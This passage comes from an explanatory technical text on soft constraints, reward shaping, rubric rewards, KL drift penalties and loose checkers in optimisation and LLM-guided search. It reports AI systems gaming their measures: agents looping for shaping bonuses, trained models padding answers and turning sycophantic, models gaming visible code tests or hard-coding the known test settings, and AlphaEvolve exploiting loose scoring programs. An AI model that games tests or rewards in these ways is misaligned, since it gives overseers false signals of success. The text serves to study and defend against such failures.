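Discounting may have contributed. The robot incurs the penalty for covering immediately, so it loses 2 to gain 1, but it incurs the penalty for keeping a load only at the end. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 14 steps away counts for 0.98, less than the reward of 1 for picking up the load. Ignoring a small extra reward for moving in the right direction, the robot gains from any pick-up at least 14 steps before the end, even if it never reaches the bin. The robot may also just have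 run out of time, since it wasted moves near the edges of the grid.

The equation also allows a hard constraint. If a program permits at most K penalised events, deliveries never fall more than K below the sensor gain in any episode, rather than only on average. Osei suggests blocking actions once the robot reaches this limit but has not tested this. Blocking the rug is simple. An undelivered load is harder to prevent because the event occurs at the last step. The program would have to forbid any pick-up that leaves too little time to reach the bin. Even then, the guarantee only limits how far deliveries can fall below the sensor gain, so a robot that never moves satisfies it with no deliveries and no sensor gain.

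## Rewards written by a language model

An agent that gets no reward until it finishes a long task may never finish it, and so have nothing to learn from. Programmers therefore add small rewards for progress, as Osei did for moves in the right direction. This is called *reward shaping*, and a language model can write the code for it. Most forms of shaping can change which policy is best, though one form can't.

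### Hints that leave the best policy alone

Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might measure how close a robot is to its goal. Whenever the robot moves from s to s′, add this to its reward:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell described this *potential-based shaping* in 1999. Over an episode that starts in s₀, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

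The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with a term in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with a term in the third, and so on, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. If episodes can end, the potential must be zero in every final state. Otherwise the leftover term favours ending in some states over others.

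With a plain bonus, nothing cancels. Suppose a robot earns 1 each time it enters a certain room, and it can step out and back in, so that it collects the bonus every second step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

Looping forever is worth more than a goal worth 10, even if the robot could reach the goal immediately. The robot also won't loop for a while and then go to the goal, because each extra loop earns 1, while delaying the goal by two steps reduces its value by only about 0.2. The robot would go to the goal only if the bonus were below 0.2.

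The bonus can instead be a potential of 1 inside the room and 0 outside. Entering then adds 0.99, and leaving one step later subtracts 1, which discounting reduces to 0.99, so the loop yields no net reward.

For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't enforce a requirement, since a penalty only works by changing which policy is best. But it can keep a hint from interfering with a penalty. In Massiani and colleagues' satellite example, if the hint about height had been written as a potential, it would not have raised the necessary penalty.

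### Searching for reward code

Two systems published in 2024, Text2Reward and Eureka, established the idea of having a language model write the reward. According to *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues (2025), both used GPT-4 to write a reward function and then refine it. Text2Reward gives the model a description of the task and a compact representation of the environment. The model returns a program that computes a *dense* reward, which gives the agent feedback throughout the task.

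Eureka relies more on selection. It runs an evolutionary search over hundreds of candidate reward programs. It trains agents with them in parallel simulations, keeps the programs that perform best and has the model write variations on those. This search removes rewards that fail to produce the measured behaviour, but it doesn't protect a requirement that nobody measures. If breaking that requirement improves the measured score, the search will favour programs that encourage it.

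### Why generated rewards fail

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, treat a bad reward function as something to debug. Nine of their thirteen tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, for example, an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the environment gives no reward before then. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a Python function that added shaping rewards, and the standard algorithm PPO trained an agent on the resulting reward for 3,000 episodes.

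Agents exploited some of these functions. One function added 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, as in the previous example, with a success rate of about 5%. In the tightest circle, the agent alternates steps forward with turns, so it earns 0.02 every second action, or about 1 in total at the study's discount factor of 0.99. In a wider circle, it turns less often and earns up to 2. MiniGrid's reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. Wang and colleagues call this failure *reward flooding*.

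Other reward functions failed because their bonuses were too small to guide the agent, or because the model had made a mistake about the environment, such as treating action 0 as a direction when it means "turn left". An agent trained on such a function performs badly, but it doesn't earn a high reward either, so this is not a leak. More training may help an agent whose reward is too weak, but an agent that is rewarded for walking in circles will get better at walking in circles.

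The repair procedure tries to tell the two apart:

1. The model writes a reward function, and a program checks that it runs.
2. An agent trains on it for 500 episodes.
3. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, the search stops. Otherwise, an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggers a warning about exploitation. If both are below 0.1, the warning is that the shaping may be too weak.
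4. The model receives its old code, the measurements, any warnings and a list of common failures, and it revises the function.

After at most three rounds, a new agent trains from scratch on the final function. In one run, the first version gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. The agent could earn up to 1 just by holding the key, as much as for reaching the goal, and it succeeded in 29% of trial episodes. The final version dropped the holding bonus, and the agent trained on it succeeded 99% of the time.

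These are the average success rates over ten runs for five of the tasks:

| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

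In the last two tasks, the agent did best without help from the model. The model's first attempts were also very uneven. Wang and colleagues took five DoorKey functions the model had written and trained agents on each one with the same five random seeds. They attributed 96% of the variation to differences between the functions, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%.

The gains from revision are large on the first two tasks, but the warnings may not be responsible for them. The revising model also received the list of common failures, which the first attempt did not have. Wang and colleagues therefore withheld parts of the feedback:

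| Feedback to the model | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Measurements and list of failures | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Measurements, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Extra training doesn't explain the gains, because the first attempts reached only 57.9% and 54.8% even when trained for 4,500 episodes, the most that the revised functions could use.

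In a stricter test, the model also received the list of failures before its first attempt, along with a full description of the environment. Haiku's first functions then reached 79.2% on DoorKey and 52.1% on KeyCorridor, and revision changed these to 94.6% and 46.5%. With the stronger Claude Opus 5, revision raised DoorKey from 91.1% to 99.9% and KeyCorridor from 84.2% to 99.9%. Across three models and two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A simple search with the same number of model calls and episodes, but no warnings, did at least as well as Haiku's revisions. The full description also eliminated invalid actions and references to undocumented data. So telling the model about flooding in advance probably achieves much of what the diagnosis does afterwards.

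The exploitation warning can also do harm. An agent that has learned to collect the key but not yet to open the door may have a high reward and a low success rate without exploiting anything. In a small test on KeyCorridor, with three runs per condition, removing the warning raised the success rate from 71% to 100%. Two simulated running tasks had no criterion for success, so their recorded success rate was always zero. The warning therefore appeared in every round, and the model kept removing useful parts of the reward.

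### Scoring answers with a rubric

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, but for many questions no program can check the answer. A common substitute is a *rubric*, a list of criteria in plain language, often written by another language model. A judge, also a language model, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of its verdicts. Even when a rubric distinguishes hard criteria from soft ones, the method in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maps both types to fixed weights, which makes a "hard" criterion a soft constraint with a different weight.

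Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of ten minor pieces of advice. An answer that includes the ambulance and three minor pieces of advice scores 8, while one that includes nine minor pieces and no ambulance scores 9. Raising the ambulance's weight above 10 would prevent this, because no amount of minor advice could then make up for leaving out the ambulance.

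A criterion's influence on the reward may differ from its stated weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good answers from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. If the judge's scores run from 0.1 to 0.9 on one criterion and from 0.4 to 0.6 on another, the first has four times the influence at the same weight.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests what this kind of trade-off does in training. It trains Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions, with three runs for each version of the reward, and reports two scores out of 100. *Coverage* is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on doctor-written criteria never used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

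| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, with conditions that void them | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
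| Everything rewritten as a single criterion | 36.9 | 33.5 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points and appropriateness fell by more than half. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. A version with answers 42% shorter still scored only 27.1 for appropriateness, so length alone didn't cause the drop.

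The incentives behind this were visible before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, mentioning an extra item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, no more than a harmless paraphrase could change it. Grouping the criteria changed the effect of a bare mention to −0.3, but deleting the key advice still lowered the reward by only 0.8. Grouping therefore seems to help by no longer rewarding padding, since the penalty for omitting key advice stayed about as small.

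Tripling the critical weights made no difference, but the increase was small. The original rubrics had 20 to 30 criteria, of which about one in seven was critical. If all the weights were equal at first, three ordinary criteria could still make up for a missed critical one after the change. To prevent that, each critical criterion would need to weigh more than all the ordinary criteria combined, perhaps around 20 times as much as a single ordinary one. The experiment didn't include a weight that large.

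### Criteria that must pass first

Grouping is only partly a hard constraint. An answer earns nothing for a group unless it meets every criterion in it, but the reward still adds up the two to five groups, so passing one can compensate for failing another. The single criterion in the last row is closer to a strict gate, since an answer earns everything or nothing. But its wording also changed, so the comparison with the weighted sum doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. It also gave the model less to learn from, because in about two thirds of the batches compared during training, every answer received the same reward.

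Partial credit and a single overall mark did as well as strict grouping, so *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't attribute the improvement to strictness. The successful versions all avoid scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results. None came close to the untrained model's appropriateness of 54.1.

Other systems apply a gate before the sum. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide the criteria for questions about images into essential and additional ones. The reward is zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Otherwise it is the weighted sum. Across 15 benchmarks and three sets of training data, models trained with this reward averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more than models trained only on the correctness of the final answer. But that comparison changes the whole reward, so it doesn't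 measure the gate's effect.

The gate is also less strict than it looks, because the program rescales the scores before applying it. If three answers score 0, 0.4 and 0.6 on an essential criterion and the threshold is 0.5, rescaling changes the scores to 0, 0.67 and 1, so the second answer now counts as a partial pass. Whether an answer passes can depend on which other answers the model produced at the same time.

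In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed violation of certain criteria cancels the credit for both the final answer and the rest of the rubric. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, also has criteria it calls non-negotiable. Breaking one only gives a penalty score to one dimension of a weighted sum, so high enough scores on the other dimensions can outweigh it. None of these experiments compares a weighted sum with a strict gate while keeping everything else the same, including the criteria and their wording.

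A gate also can't fix a criterion that doesn't capture its intended meaning. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that satisfy a rubric's literal wording but violate its meaning, for instance by writing long answers that only appear complete.

### The penalty for drifting

Many training methods try to limit such exploitation with a penalty for moving away from the original model. They maximise

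expected reward − β × drift

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far the new model has drifted from the original. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the original. The penalty on this drift is a soft constraint with weight β. If the reward is reliable for answers like the original model's, staying close to that model should prevent the worst exploits.

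Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They write the reward as true quality plus an error, and the result depends on how often the error is extremely large. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

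The proof constructs a policy that behaves like the original model except that it produces answers with a reward above t more often, with probability c/t. This raises the average reward by about c or more, whatever t is. With c = 10, the drift depends on how rare such answers were originally:

| Reward t | New probability | Drift if the original probability was 1/t³ | Drift if it was e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
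| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed column, the same gain needs less and less drift, because the policy uses the exploit less often and the drift grows only with the logarithm of the exploit's original rarity. In the light-tailed column, that logarithm grows as fast as the reward, so the drift never falls. With heavy tails, some policy can therefore reach any average reward with arbitrarily little drift. Neither a finite β nor a hard cap on drift prevents this. As in the problems that were not calm, the gain per unit of violation has no upper limit.

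If the extreme rewards come from the error and true quality has light tails, the policy's reward is enormous, but its true quality falls back to the original model's level, or below, as the drift approaches zero. If the error and quality are instead independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, true quality grows without limit as β is lowered.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and drift would grow together. They also examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They then searched for an input with a very high reward. A policy that gave the best input they found as 1% of its answers would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, at a drift of 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and newer reward models may behave differently.

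A bounded reward rules out heavy tails. The medical rubric score always lies between 0 and 1, so this theorem can't explain the collapse in appropriateness. Light tails aren't enough protection, because in practice the error and the quality are probably not independent. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists biases such as a judge's preference for long answers. With that bias, padding an answer can raise the error while lowering the quality.

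Later experiments found that the penalty reduces exploitation but also suppresses useful learning. In the medical experiment, which otherwise used no drift penalty, setting β to 0.04 restored appropriateness only because the model stayed close to its untrained behaviour. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained several models with and without the penalty. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

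| Measure | Before training | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user who disagrees) | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 |
| Gaming the visible code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% |
| Passing hidden code tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% |

The penalty removed 41% of the increase in sycophancy but also 26% of the gain in helpfulness. The tradeoff was worse on the coding tasks, where the penalty removed 25% of the increase in gaming and 42% of the gain in hidden tests passed. Drift is a poor proxy for the requirement because the penalty applies to improvements as well as exploits.

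Beigi and colleagues kept the drift penalty and trained a classifier to recognise exploits. They multiplied the reward by the classifier's estimate of the probability that an answer was genuine. Gaming fell to 18.4%, and the model passed 38.4% of the hidden tests. The multiplication removes almost all the reward from an exploit that the classifier confidently recognises, however high the original reward, but very little from one that it misses.

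## Tolerances, samples and averages in the check

An optimiser can exploit a tolerance, a sample or an average in the check, even when the constraint matches the requirement exactly. Most tests accept a small violation because computers round numbers. Some conditions must hold at infinitely many points, so a program can only test a sample of them or average the results.

### What a tolerance is worth

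In the problem of minimising (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, a check that accepts any x up to 1 + ε effectively loosens the limit by ε. A small tolerance therefore lowers the minimum by about 4ε, which is the constraint's multiplier times ε. A larger penalty weight doesn't prevent this, because the check counts no violation until x exceeds 1 + ε.

A small tolerance on the squared violation allows a much larger improvement in the objective than the same tolerance on the violation itself. If the check accepts (x − 1)² ≤ 0.00000001, x can reach 1.0001, which improves the objective by 0.0004. The same tolerance on the violation itself would allow an improvement of only 0.00000004.

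### Twenty-six circles in a square

Small tolerances matter when people compare records to many decimal places. One such record is the largest known sum of radii for 26 circles packed without overlap in a unit square. Several recent records come from systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a search program and a checker scores each version. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes one of these systems. Its main run used an open-source OpenEvolve checker that lets circles overlap or cross a wall by up to one millionth. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used the same tolerance.

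With a tolerance of ε, two touching circles may overlap by ε, so every radius can grow by ε/2. For 26 circles, that adds 13ε to the score. The enlarged circles cross the walls by at most ε/2. Scaling the whole layout up by a factor of 1 + ε uses the rest of the wall tolerance and adds about 2.6ε. Reversing these two steps turns any packing that passes the tolerant check into a strictly valid one, so the tolerance can raise the best score by at most about 15.6ε, or 0.0000156 for a tolerance of one millionth.

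| Packing | Score with tolerance | Strictly valid score |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | – | 2.63586276 |
| ShinkaEvolve, tolerant check | 2.63598310 | 2.63598284 after shrinking |
| ShinkaEvolve, exact check | – | 2.63597771 |
| ThetaEvolve | 2.6359857 | 2.63598308 after shrinking |

ShinkaEvolve's tolerant and exact runs were separate and found different packings, so the 0.0000054 difference between their scores doesn't measure the leak. Lange and colleagues made the tolerant packing exact by cutting every radius by 0.00000001, which lowered its score by 0.00000026. A cut of that size can remove an overlap of at most 0.00000002, so the packing had used no more than 2% of the tolerance. The repaired packing still scored higher than the one from the exact run, which had needed more attempts. Lange and colleagues conclude that a relaxed check can be useful during the search if a repair follows.

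ThetaEvolve seems to have used more of the tolerance. It can also train the language model by reinforcement learning on the checker's scores. Its best score under the tolerant check was 2.6359857 with training and 2.6359834 without it. These are 0.0000026 and 0.0000003 higher than the score of the best strictly valid packing that Wang and colleagues obtained by shrinking their circles. The extra score after training therefore probably came mostly from the tolerance, although each figure is only the best of three runs.

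Under the strict check, ThetaEvolve's record beats ShinkaEvolve's by 0.00000024. The tolerance adds more than sixty times that much to a score, so comparing one system's tolerant score with the other's strict score would mean little. ThetaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve's published packing is 0.00012, about eight times what the tolerance adds, so it holds under either check.

### When shrinking is not possible

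Cutting every radius by ε repairs any packing that passes the tolerant check and lowers the sum of the radii by 26ε. This works because smaller circles are still allowed, but many problems can't be repaired this way. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, another system that evolves programs, on 67 mathematical problems. One problem asks how many spheres of the same size can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number from 592 to 593. Shrinking the spheres would change the problem, so the researchers required the overlaps to add up to less than about 10⁻²⁰, which was small enough for them to prove that an arrangement with no overlaps exists nearby.

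Georgiev and colleagues had no such proof for *spherical designs*. These are sets of points on a sphere chosen so that every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. The researchers accepted a set if its error, a sum of squares, was below 0.00000001, so one of the quantities that should be zero could be nearly 0.0001. They call these sets high-precision candidates and leave the proof to future work.

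A checker can also use the tolerance to tighten a limit, requiring x ≤ 1 − ε instead of accepting x ≤ 1 + ε. In a test with blocks stacked over the edge of a table, the checker accepted a stack only if its centre of mass was inside the edge by more than a set tolerance. AlphaEvolve's program placed the centre of mass inside by exactly twice that tolerance. This reduced the overhang by a tiny amount, but meant that a rounding error could not make the stack tip over the edge.

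### Violations between the test points

A condition that must hold at every point of an interval is really infinitely many constraints. Suppose the problem is to maximise x subject to

x ≤ (t − a)² for every t between −1 and 1

where the optimiser also chooses a, between −0.5 and 0.5. The right-hand side is zero at t = a, so the best permitted x is zero. Now suppose a program tests only the 11 points −1, −0.8, −0.6 and so on up to 1. The optimiser can set a = 0.1, halfway between two test points, and x = 0.01 passes. With 101 points, it can still reach 0.0001.

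A safe check has to allow for how much the right-hand side could change between the test points. Here it never changes faster than 3 per unit of t, and every t is within 0.1 of one of the 11 test points. If x is at least 0.3 below the right-hand side at every test point, the constraint must hold everywhere. The best x that passes is then −0.29, so this guarantee lowers x by much more than the leak raised it. With 101 points, the reduction falls to about 0.03.

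Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions. One cause they list is that the checker tested conditions such as positivity only in a discrete form, although they should hold everywhere.

The clearest case concerns triangles in networks. The *edge density* of a network is the share of pairs of points that are linked, and its *triangle density* is the share of triples whose three points are all linked. Mathematicians already knew the lowest possible triangle density for every edge density, and the researchers tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover this curve. It submitted 100 networks at a time. The scoring program plotted their densities, joined the points with straight lines and gave higher scores for a smaller area underneath.

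The true curve of minimum triangle density against edge density bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line joining two of them can pass below it. At an edge density of 1/2, a large network can have almost no triangles, and at 2/3 the minimum triangle density is 0.222. Halfway between these points, the straight line gives 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and it scored better than the true curve.

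The fix uses a limit on how fast the true curve can rise. As the edge density grows, the lowest triangle density never falls, and it rises by at most three times the increase in edge density. The new scoring program drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to its right, then measured the area below all these lines. No set of networks can bring that area below the true one. With only the two networks above, the bound halfway between them is 0.222, which is too high but safe. Adding networks lowers the bound, and with this scoring AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

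Another leak came from numerical integration, in which a program estimates the area under a curve from its height at selected points. When Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function for one inequality, it always eventually produced a highly irregular one that exploited the integration method and earned an impossibly high score. They did not rerun this problem, but they suggest allowing only step functions with fixed step widths, a restriction that had worked on similar inequalities.

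A rigorous check usually lowers the score. One of the problems is to find the largest object that can move through a corridor with two turns in different planes. A program can't test every position along the way, so the researchers used very small movements and counted only the parts of the object that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. They proved that AlphaEvolve's object has a volume of at least 1.81, while their estimate was 1.84. The best earlier candidate had an estimated volume of 1.77.

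Checking only a sample of points is harmless when one suitable point is enough to prove the result. Schmeisser's conjecture says that, for certain polynomials, every point in a particular region lies within a distance of 1 of a critical point, where the polynomial's slope is zero. A single point in the region more than 1 away from every critical point would disprove it. AlphaEvolve found no counterexample. The researchers tested only selected points of the region, so they could have missed one, but any they found would have been real.

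A check can also sample too few cases of a problem. For a puzzle about placing tiles on an n × n grid, the prompt specified a method that works for every n, but the scoring program tested only values of n that were perfect squares, such as 16 and 25, so working for other sizes did not raise the score. One resulting program was optimal for perfect squares and inconsistent for other sizes.

People were responsible for the check in all these cases. AlphaEvolve's users typically supply the scoring program, and Georgiev and colleagues describe the mistake in the triangle problem as their own. Wang and colleagues found several typos in one of AlphaEvolve's published checkers, so it scored a different problem from the intended one. These cases therefore show what a search guided by a language model does with a loose check, but not how often language models write loose checks.

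### Adding up the violations

Even a program that could test every point would still have to combine the violations into one number. If a is fixed at zero, the problem becomes

maximise x subject to x ≤ t² for every t between −1 and 1

and the solution is x = 0. For a small positive x, the constraint fails between t = −√x and t = √x. This stretch is 2√x long, and the average overshoot along it is 2x/3, so the total overshoot is (4/3)x√x. With a penalty weight of ρ, the optimiser maximises

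x − ρ·(4/3)x√x

The slope of this expression is 1 − 2ρ√x, which is zero at x = 1/(4ρ²). For ρ = 10 the violation is 0.0025, and for ρ = 100 it is 0.000025, but no finite weight brings it to zero. As x shrinks, the overshoot becomes both smaller and confined to a shorter stretch, so the penalty falls faster than the gain. Other ways of combining the overshoots give different results:

| What the penalty counts | Amount for small x | Best x |
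|---|---|---|
| Total overshoot | (4/3)x√x | 1/(4ρ²), never zero |
| Average over the whole interval | (2/3)x√x | 1/ρ², never zero |
| Average over the part that violates the constraint | (2/3)x | Zero from ρ = 1.5 |
| Largest overshoot | x | Zero from ρ = 1 |

As in earlier examples, a weight exactly at the threshold leaves ties, and a slightly larger one removes them.

The two averages are easy to confuse in code. A line that averages max(0, x − t²) over all the test points includes the zeros from points where the constraint holds, and these zeros lower the average penalty.

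Conn and Gould (1987), in *An Exact Penalty Function for Semi-Infinite Programming*, study this difficulty in general, for problems with finitely many variables but infinitely many constraints. They note that an earlier penalty based on total overshoot is not exact because it penalises violations too weakly. They fix this by dividing the total by the size of the region where the constraint fails. They prove that the new penalty is exact for a class of convex problems, and near a solution for more general ones, under several regularity conditions. Their formula for a sufficient weight gives 4 in this example, where 1.5 is enough. They leave a penalty on the largest overshoot to future work.

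A penalty on the ordinary average overshoot becomes exact again when the average is taken over a finite set of test points, but only if the penalty's weight is large. Suppose a program averages the overshoot over 101 evenly spaced points, one of which is t = 0. A tiny violation then occurs only at that point, and averaging divides it by 101, so the weight must be at least 101. With 1,001 points, it must be at least 1,001. Adding points narrows the gaps but raises the required weight. For a penalty on the largest overshoot, the minimum weight is 1 in both cases.

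Averaging also weakens a hard limit. If a check requires the average overshoot over the whole interval to be at most one millionth, x can reach 0.00013, about 130 times the tolerance. A large violation on a short stretch can pass because the average stays small, just as a limit on average cost let a robot wreck itself on one trip in ten.

To use the largest overshoot, a program has to search for it over t at every proposed x. In this example the worst point is always t = 0, but in harder problems it moves with the solution and there may be several. If the search misses the worst point, the optimiser can again gain from a violation there. Conn and Gould's penalty has the same problem, because a program has to estimate the penalty's integrals from a finite number of points.

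## Testing a specification for leaks

Penalty theory suggests a way to find out whether a specification leaks and why:

1. Write a checker from the original requirement, without looking at the generated formula or code.
2. Solve the problem twice, once with the condition as a hard constraint and once with the penalty.
3. Compare the penalty weight with the multiplier from the hard version.
4. Search harder, leaving the specification unchanged.
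5. Multiply the objective by 2, 4, 8 and so on, leaving the penalty unchanged.
6. Plot the checker's violation against both kinds of pressure, then repeat with larger weights.

Each step relies on results that hold for simple problems. The full procedure and the patterns it should produce are derived from theory, and nobody appears to have tested them on specifications written by a language model.

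### The independent checker

The checker measures how far a finished plan breaks the requirement, in units such as minutes after closing time. It should calculate those minutes from the route itself, because a figure copied from the optimisation model, such as the value of a slack variable, would repeat any mistake in the model's formula.

Matching a known optimal value is a weaker test. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts label 6,292 formulations written by language models. For the worst model, 31.1% of the formulations that reached the right optimal value still misstated the problem.

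The optimiser must never receive the checker's results. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models speed up programs for a graphics chip over 10 to 15 rounds. A new version replaced the old one if it scored better on a few known settings, and Gallego tested only the final version on a held-out setting. Of 53 programs that beat the starting program on the known settings, 16 failed to do so on the held-out one. Nine of those 16 were tuned to the known settings, though nobody had asked the models to game the score. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for d = 2, the only value in the known settings. The program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on those settings, but only 0.90 times as fast when d was 3.

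Three of the task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out setting, and models wrote special code for it. When Gallego removed that information and repeated the search, GPT-5.5's held-out result on one task fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times. Hiding the setting doesn't help if it is easy to guess. Testing on grid sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed some tuned programs only because the models had prepared for powers of two.

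Feedback also raises the number of test cases a checker needs. Suppose a search runs for ten rounds, and we want 95% confidence that its final score overstates the true average by no more than a tenth of the score range. Gallego calculates that this takes about 530 randomly drawn cases if each round reveals only which program is better, and about 67,000 if each round reveals full scores. The experiments used three cases. A program fixed before the test needs only about 150 for the same kind of bound.

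### A perfect score on a weak test

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes a search that reached a perfect score too easily. The search concerned the *resolution of singularities*, which smooths out the sharp points of a geometric shape in repeated steps. To prove that the steps end, mathematicians look for a *ranking function*, which gives each stage a value that keeps falling but can't fall forever. Nobody knows a general ranking function for some number systems, so Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to look for one in a simplified simulation.

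The check used 71 shapes and required the best value so far to improve at least once every five steps. After 24 hours, AlphaEvolve had a function that met this requirement on all 71 shapes. The function returned five whole numbers, which were compared in lexicographic order.

GPT-5.2 Pro then helped find a shape outside the test set on which the function fails. The function's best value on that shape reached (3, 915, 522, 5000, 220) and did not improve for the next five steps. At one of those steps the value was (3, 999, 511, 4770, 210), which is worse in lexicographic order because the second number is higher, even though the last three are lower.

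Bérczi added this shape and other difficult ones, bringing the test set to 100 shapes, and restarted the search from the old function. About four hours later, AlphaEvolve had a new function with no violations on any of them. This is better evidence than the first perfect score because the set now includes a case the earlier function failed, but the test is still finite, and Bérczi states the general claim only as a conjecture.

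The first few runs had also produced functions that exploited quantities that grow with time, such as the number of traces that past steps had left in the shape. A value that falls as a counter rises will always improve. One fix was to run each function twice on the same input and require the same output, but this can't detect a counter that is part of the input. The final functions still use a total that grows at every step for as long as the process keeps choosing the same variable. Bérczi argues that such inputs are acceptable because genuine resolution algorithms also keep a record of past steps.

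### Comparing the hard and soft versions

With a checker in place, solving both versions narrows down the cause:

| Hard version | Soft version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | No violation | The weight is sufficient for this data |
| No violation | Violation | The penalty is too low or never exact |
| Violation | Violation | The formula is unfaithful, or a check is loose |
| No solution | Violation | The requirements conflict, at least as written |

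A violation that appears only in the soft version can also come from a poor search. To check for this, one can calculate the soft version's total (objective plus penalties) for the hard version's plan. If that total is lower than the soft plan's, the solver missed a better answer, and the weight may be fine.

For continuous convex problems, most solvers report the multiplier along with the hard solution. Suppose the problem is to minimise (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, with an absolute-value penalty of 5 per unit of violation. The multiplier is 4, so the penalty is 1.25 times the multiplier, and the objective can be scaled up by 25% before the specification leaks. Without convexity, a ratio above 1 rules out only small violations, since the penalty needed to prevent larger ones can be much higher. Discrete problems have no multipliers, but solving again with the limit loosened by one unit gives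 the gain from that unit, which can be compared with the penalty.

If the multiplier is zero, the comparison does not test the weight, and the tester needs data that make the constraint bind. *StarOR* (2026) has a language model plan such cases, including scarce resources, a surge in demand and problems that are only just feasible. Varying the data this way also allows Li and Hai's falsification tests.

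### Scaling up the objective

Now multiply the objective by k and keep the weight at 5:

minimise k(x − 3)² + 5·max(0, x − 1)

If v = x − 1 is the violation, the slope above the limit is 2k(v − 2) + 5. The slope is zero at v = 2 − 5/(2k), and when this value of v is negative, the solution stays at x = 1.

| Objective multiplied by | Multiplier | Penalty weight | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
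| 1.25 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 1.375 |

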